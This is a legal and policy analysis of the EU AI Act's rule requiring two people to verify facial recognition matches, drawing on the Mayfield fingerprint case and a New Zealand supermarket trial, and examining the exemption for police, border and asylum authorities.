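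In the 2023 study, 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects. The second group's task resembled match review. The robot made no mistakes in the first three blocks of images, then missed five defects in the fourth. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, and students working alone found 4.2.

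Yet both groups inspected almost the entire surface of the boards and did not rush. The researchers suspect that students in the robot group looked at everything but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an inspector who checks the logs for very quick confirmations would catch only the most obvious neglect. Measuring each reviewer's errors is more informative than timing their reviews.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

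The best-documented failure of repeated checking is the FBI's misidentification of a fingerprint after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Spanish police had found the print on a plastic bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database and attributed the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the identification, and the head of the unit agreed. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2006) reports that the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day.

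The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) repeats the earlier finding that the FBI laboratory's examiners violated no explicit rule. But the verifier knew that a colleague had already identified Mayfield, and an international panel of experts concluded that this knowledge had tainted the later examinations.

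A blind check might also have failed. Mayfield's print looked unusually like the one on the bag, and the Office of the Inspector General treated this similarity as a major cause of the error. Searching a large database had turned up a convincing lookalike, as a face search can. The Office rejected the theory that the examiners had trusted the computer too much, noting that the search had returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield's print in fourth place. The examiners had also declined to identify anyone from several other searches.

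The laboratory had chosen the verifier for his reputation as a skilled examiner, but he was a contractor checking a supervisor's work, a position that makes it awkward to object. The Act's requirement that reviewers have the necessary "authority" would be relevant here, whatever part rank played in this case.

On 13 April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison had produced a negative result, and the inspector general counts the failure to re-examine the print after that report among the major causes of the error. Article 14(5) would not clearly have helped, because it does not specify what should happen if someone disagrees after two people have confirmed a match. A deployer needs its own rule for reopening such a match.

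The laboratory later made two changes that a face-search team could copy. Examiners must document what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at any candidate's print. This makes it harder to reinterpret an unclear detail to fit the candidate, a form of circular reasoning that the inspector general found in the Mayfield examination. In the cases with the greatest risk of error, a second examiner works without knowing the first one's conclusion.

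For an ordinary verification, the FBI still gives the second examiner the first one's notes. It requires verification of every identification but not of exclusions, so the second examiner can infer the first one's conclusion just from receiving the file. Blind verification can also follow an exclusion or an inconclusive result, and the laboratory announced that it would include decoy non-matches, according to the Office of the Inspector General. If examiners disagree, they must try to resolve the matter together, and unresolved disputes go up the management chain. The case file must record the disagreement, but having the examiners discuss it until they agree could give the more senior one an advantage.

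### A two-person check in supermarkets

New Zealand supermarkets have tried something closer to the EU rule. Between February and September 2024, the grocery company Foodstuffs North Island ran live facial recognition against a watchlist. The trial covered 25 shops and scanned more than 225.9 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. RNZ (2025), the national broadcaster, reported from the official inquiry that two trained staff verified match alerts so that a human decision was part of the process. That purpose doesn't require the second person to check the match without knowing what the first decided.

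The Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. The Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* adds that the trial reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. But Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, argues that the same inquiry exposed serious accuracy problems. A trial can comply with privacy law and deter violence even if staff sometimes stop the wrong customer, and legal compliance doesn't prove that both people looked carefully at every alert.

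The quality of the second check matters at the scale of the trial. For illustration, if the system had raised a false alert for one face in a million, staff would have received about 226 false alerts. At the error rates in the earlier example, one reviewer would have confirmed 45 of them. Two reviewers would have confirmed 9 if their errors were independent and 27 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Each confirmation could lead shop staff to confront an innocent customer.

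### Conditions for an effective check

The rule should work best when each reviewer records an answer before learning the other's. The software can enforce this by hiding the first answer and giving both reviewers the original images, so that neither works from the other's crop or notes. Changing the pairs may also help, since a reviewer who always follows the same reliable colleague has good reason to check less carefully.

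Reviewers also need to know that someone will assess each person's work as well as the team's. Planted false matches make this possible, and the results would show which reviewers need training or a different job.

A deployer should decide in advance what happens when the reviewers disagree. Letting one rejection block the match gives the strongest protection. If the deployer allows a third opinion, more false matches will get through. The third reviewer should work blind, and the deployer should record all three answers.

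A deployer can use the same planted matches to measure how much the second reviewer adds. Suppose two reviewers each confirm 20 out of 100 planted false matches. If their errors were independent, they would both confirm about 4 of the same ones. If they both confirm 12, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the second reviewer stops 8 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, half as many as an independent reviewer would. A hundred planted matches give only a rough estimate, and the deployer must record each reviewer's answer separately to make the comparison.

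## The exemption for police, migration, border and asylum authorities

Article 14(5) exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person rule if Union or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". National governments added this exemption in 2022. Neither the European Commission's proposal nor the European Parliament's version of the rule contained it.

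### How the exemption entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required at least two people to verify and confirm a match, whoever was using the system. It did not require them to work separately or have any particular competence. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the proposal's wording next to the Parliament's later amendment.

Governments then negotiated the text in the Council of the EU, which adopts most EU laws jointly with the Parliament. A working paper, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), collects comments from 17 of them. Spain and France wanted to cut the number of reviewers to one. Spain argued that border authorities use biometric identification so often that double verification could greatly complicate their work and tie up an unreasonable number of trained staff. Spain's wording would still have required the single reviewer to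 be qualified in AI and in the risks of remote biometric identification. France called the rule burdensome and wanted governments to have some leeway in applying it.

Portugal wanted a stricter rule. It objected to two people checking a match side by side at the same screen, and suggested that one of them could be on the spot, looking at the person from a different perspective. One wording it proposed was "a separate/independent assessment by each of them". The published paper omits some passages, so it may not show every government's position.

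In January 2022 France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The draft added the word "separately" to make the oversight effective, a change close to Portugal's request. Portugal had put a slash between "separate" and "independent", which suggests that its government saw them as much the same and gives some support to reading the final rule as requiring a blind check. But the drafters had seen both words and chose the weaker one, which counts against that reading. Neither inference is strong, because negotiators often settle on a word without agreeing on what it means.

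The Council of the EU's draft of October 2022, written by the Czech presidency, extended an exception "also to law enforcement and immigration authorities". The word "also" implies that an earlier draft had a narrower exception, perhaps for border control, given Spain's comments. The Council's draft of November 2022 contains the exemption almost exactly as it now stands. The governments' permanent representatives agreed unanimously to send that draft to ministers, who adopted it on 6 December, according to the Council's press release.

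The Parliament's amendments, adopted in June 2023, required the two reviewers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and exempted nobody. The final Act combines the Parliament's and the Council's additions.

| Text | "Separately" | Competence requirement | Exemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No | No | No |
| Council position, December 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |
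| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Final Act, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### When the exemption applies

An authority can't exempt itself from the two-person rule. A police chief who considers second reviewers a waste of time must still appoint them unless Union or national law lifts the requirement. If neither deals with the question, the rule applies to the police as it does to private organisations such as football clubs.

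It is less clear how explicit the law has to be. A statute would clearly be enough if it said that Article 14(5) is disproportionate for a certain type of police search and so does not apply. A law that merely requires a check by one expert is a harder case. The EU's rules for Eurodac, the asylum fingerprint database, have long required a fingerprint expert in the receiving country to check the result of a comparison. Under Prüm II, the EU regulation on exchanging police data, qualified staff in the country that ran the search confirm a match before the other country sends personal details.

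A law that asks for one expert seems a weak basis for claiming the exemption. An authority could argue that the legislature evidently thought one was enough, but that is different from considering two disproportionate, and legislators who acted before the AI Act can't have weighed a requirement that didn't exist. EU courts also tend to interpret exceptions to protective rules narrowly. A government that wants to rely on the exemption would be much safer with an explicit provision.

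It is unclear whether such a provision could cover all police work. The exemption refers to systems used for broad purposes such as law enforcement, which suggests that a legislature may exempt a whole category. But the word "disproportionate" suggests a narrower exemption, because proportionality normally involves weighing a burden against a benefit in a particular kind of situation. A second check may be excessive when police are trying to identify an armed attacker just seen on camera, but reasonable when a detective is searching last month's shoplifting footage.

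The European Commission's summary of Article 14 describes the exemption fairly narrowly, as covering "specific law enforcement or border control scenarios". However, the summary is not binding, and the article itself doesn't contain the word "specific". Courts could still review a blanket exemption, since governments must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when they apply EU law. But the exemption applies where the law *considers* the rule disproportionate, and a government would argue that this wording leaves the judgment largely to legislators.

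Article 14(5) doesn't require a government to notify the Commission when it uses the exemption, to publish its reasons or to show that it considered a milder alternative. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular police force is exempt has to search its country's police and immigration laws, as well as EU law.

### Whether one human check remains

The exemption removes "the requirement for a separate verification by at least two natural persons" and does not replace it. Spain and France had asked for one reviewer instead of two. The article has no separate sentence requiring verification by one person, so an exempt authority's remaining duties come mostly from other provisions. One could argue instead that the exemption removes only the second person and that the duty to verify a match survives.

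The general duties in Articles 14(4) and 26(2) still apply, so an exempt authority must appoint competent, trained overseers who can disregard the system's output. But these duties concern oversight of the system and don't clearly require anyone to examine every match.

Two further provisions apply specifically to law enforcement. Article 5(3) covers live identification in publicly accessible spaces, and Article 26(10) covers searches of recordings. Both prohibit decisions with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. They protect people less than the two-person rule does in two respects.

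The word "solely" allows an authority to rely on other evidence without checking the match itself. Suppose software matches a burglar's image to a man who lives nearby, and the police arrest him. They relied on both the match and the address, so the decision did not rest solely on the software's output, even if nobody compared the two faces. The man would first have to get his case before a court, which might well ask whether the address added anything, since thousands of other people live nearby too.

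Second, the prohibitions cover only decisions with an adverse legal effect. An arrest warrant surely has one, but it is doubtful whether a brief street identity check does. Article 14(5) covers any "action or decision", so without the exemption it would arguably protect people from being stopped because of an unreviewed match.

The Act also requires the police to get authorisation for some searches. For live identification in public places, they normally need it in advance from a court or an independent authority. For a targeted search of recordings for a suspect or convicted person, they must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need this authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. Such a search starts with an unknown face, so it can return a convincing lookalike. Even when a judge authorises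 a search, the judge doesn't check whether the police have found the right person.

Data protection law sets further limits. The EU directive on data protection in law enforcement allows the police to process biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary. It also prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them with safeguards that include a right to human intervention. Migration and asylum authorities generally come under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has a similar rule. These rules on automated decisions mainly protect against decisions made without meaningful human judgment, so a single reviewer who seriously assesses the match would satisfy them, even if that reviewer makes many mistakes.

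The exemption may also weaken the records. If nobody verifies a match under Article 14(5), there may be no reviewer to record in the log that Article 12(3) requires. A person who later challenges the match could then find it harder to establish who checked it, or whether anyone did.

### The case for the exemption

Urgency is the best argument for the exemption. If a live system recognises a man wanted for a shooting as he walks through a station, he may be gone before a second trained reviewer can check the match. Officers who approach him can also check his identity on the spot, which may correct a false match faster than a second review of the photograph.

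A second reviewer adds little delay if both reviewers are available, because they can work at the same time and the police wait only for the slower one. The delay comes mainly from finding a second person, so the argument that urgent cases can't wait for two reviewers depends largely on staffing. That argument is also weak when the police search old recordings, because a few more minutes rarely matter.

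Staffing is a problem for small units. Keeping one extra reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees on a 40-hour week, before holidays and sick leave. At a remote border post with a handful of alerts a day, those employees would spend most of their time waiting. However, Recital 73 allows the two reviewers to belong to different bodies, so a national centre could provide the second check for many posts. This would require a secure connection and some coordination, but it weakens the claim that two reviewers are disproportionate everywhere.

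Spain also pointed out that police decisions are always subject to judicial control and can be appealed. This safeguard is important but usually comes after the police have acted. Brandon Mayfield, whom the FBI misidentified from a fingerprint, spent two weeks in custody before his release.

Authorities with specialists have a better argument for the exemption. Research on pooled judgments suggests that one forensic examiner can be about as accurate as two less thoroughly trained reviewers together. A police force that sends every match to such an examiner might reasonably see little need to add a colleague who has only taken a short course. But the Act doesn't make the exemption conditional on having a specialist. Spain's proposal would have required special qualifications for the one remaining reviewer, whereas an exempt authority has to meet only the general standard in Article 26(2).

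### Border traffic and Frontex's question

Spain's main argument, the volume of border traffic, has become much less convincing since 2021 because most routine border checks fall outside the two-person rule. An automatic gate compares a traveller's face with their own passport, which is one-to-one verification. Even searching a large database for a traveller's fingerprints is unlikely to count as remote biometric identification, because the traveller takes an active part by placing their fingers on a scanner.

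The Council made this clearer in the October 2022 draft. It put the word "remote" back into the definition, partly to remove doubts about fingerprint identification systems, and specified that remote identification happens without people's active involvement. This took much of the border traffic out of the rule's scope. The same draft also widened the exemption, which gave immigration authorities a way to avoid the rule for the rest.

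Frontex, the EU's border agency, was still unsure what the rule covered after the legislators had agreed on the final text. Frontex's *Questions*, a list from June 2024, asks whether verification by two people is "limited to AI remote biometric identification". Article 14(5) clearly limits it to those systems, which are listed in point 1(a) of Annex III. The list also mentions software that only detects whether a person is in a video, which the rule doesn't cover because the software identifies nobody.

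Contactless fingerprinting is harder to classify. Frontex asks how the Act would treat taking fingerprints with a phone camera away from a border crossing, for example to collect data for Eurodac. The agency calls this "remote fingerprint acquisition" because the finger doesn't touch a sensor. But the Act's test is active involvement, and someone who holds out a hand for an officer's phone is probably taking an active part, so the two-person rule probably wouldn't apply. The rule could apply if a camera captured fingerprints without people's knowledge and software searched a database for them. It's uncomfortable that the classification may depend on cooperation from someone who feels unable to refuse, though the same is true of the football supporter at the only gate.

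Joint operations complicate the exemption. Frontex manages a pool of equipment, some of which belongs to member states, and asks who bears the deployer's duties when it uses a country's AI system. The Act doesn't specify whose exemption applies if the country that owns a camera system has exempted its border guards but the country where the system operates has not. The safest course would be to keep the second reviewer. A provider that builds a two-person lock into its software may need to let customers switch it on and off according to the applicable law.

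### The case against the exemption

The most obvious objection to the exemption is that it removes the second check where a mistake can do the most damage. Police who rely on a wrong match can arrest the wrong person, and a wrong match in a migration case could contribute to detention or deportation. These harms are more serious than a football club banning the wrong supporter. If proportionality means balancing the burden of a check against the harm it prevents, the case for a second reviewer is often stronger for these authorities than for private companies.

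*Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, criticises the Act's exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities more broadly. It argues that the exceptions leave these authorities with very limited accountability and that marginalised and racialised people will suffer most from the resulting systems. It cites a 2018 study of 12 member states that found ethnic disparities in at least some stages of their criminal justice systems. If a group's over-representation in a police database also produces more convincing false matches for its members, a second reviewer could catch some of them before the police act.

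The objection is stronger when the authority works in secret. A shopper wrongly accused of theft by staff usually knows about it, but someone the police wrongly match may be under investigation for weeks without finding out, and so can't point out the mistake. The authority's internal checks matter more when outsiders are less able to correct its errors.

Statewatch also blames police lobbying for many of the Act's loopholes. In May 2022, the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for police exemptions. According to an internal document, an informal group of senior officers called the European Clearing Board brought about "important changes in the Council position" on matters including remote biometrics, fingerprinting and the publication of AI systems that the police use. Two of these match the October 2022 draft, which clarified that fingerprint identification was outside the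 definition and exempted police systems from registration in an EU database. The passage doesn't mention the two-person rule. The same lobbying could plausibly have helped to widen the exemption from that rule too, but comments from Spain and France in 2021 show that they wanted fewer reviewers well before the police chiefs' statement.

Portugal's government raised a different concern about Article 14(5), warning that human supervision is no panacea and must not serve to legitimise systems that violate fundamental rights. On this view, even a strict two-person rule could do harm if it made an unacceptable system look safe. This is a good reason not to treat the rule as permission to use face recognition, but it does little to justify exempting the police, who would then use the same systems with fewer checks.

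The critics are more convincing about searches of recordings, while the authorities are more convincing about some live alerts. A legislature could therefore, for example, let officers approach a person after one review if waiting would endanger someone's life, but require a second reviewer to confirm the match before the police seek a warrant or enter the person in another database. Article 26(10) also explicitly allows member states to pass stricter laws on searches of recordings, so a government could leave the exemption unused and require a blind second check.

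### What the rule would still cover

If every country exempted all four areas completely, the two-person rule would mainly apply to private deployers. Among the Commission's examples, it would still cover a football club searching stadium footage and a broadcaster looking for politicians in its archive. It would also cover public bodies that use remote biometric identification for other purposes. It would not cover a police search in a burglary investigation. A company that searched footage for the police could also be exempt, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes activities carried out on their behalf.

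This remaining group could be small, since data protection law already prevents many private organisations from identifying people by their faces without consent. The result would also be rather odd, because a club would need two competent people to confirm a match before banning a supporter for fighting, while police given the same footage could run their own search and start an investigation without a second reviewer.
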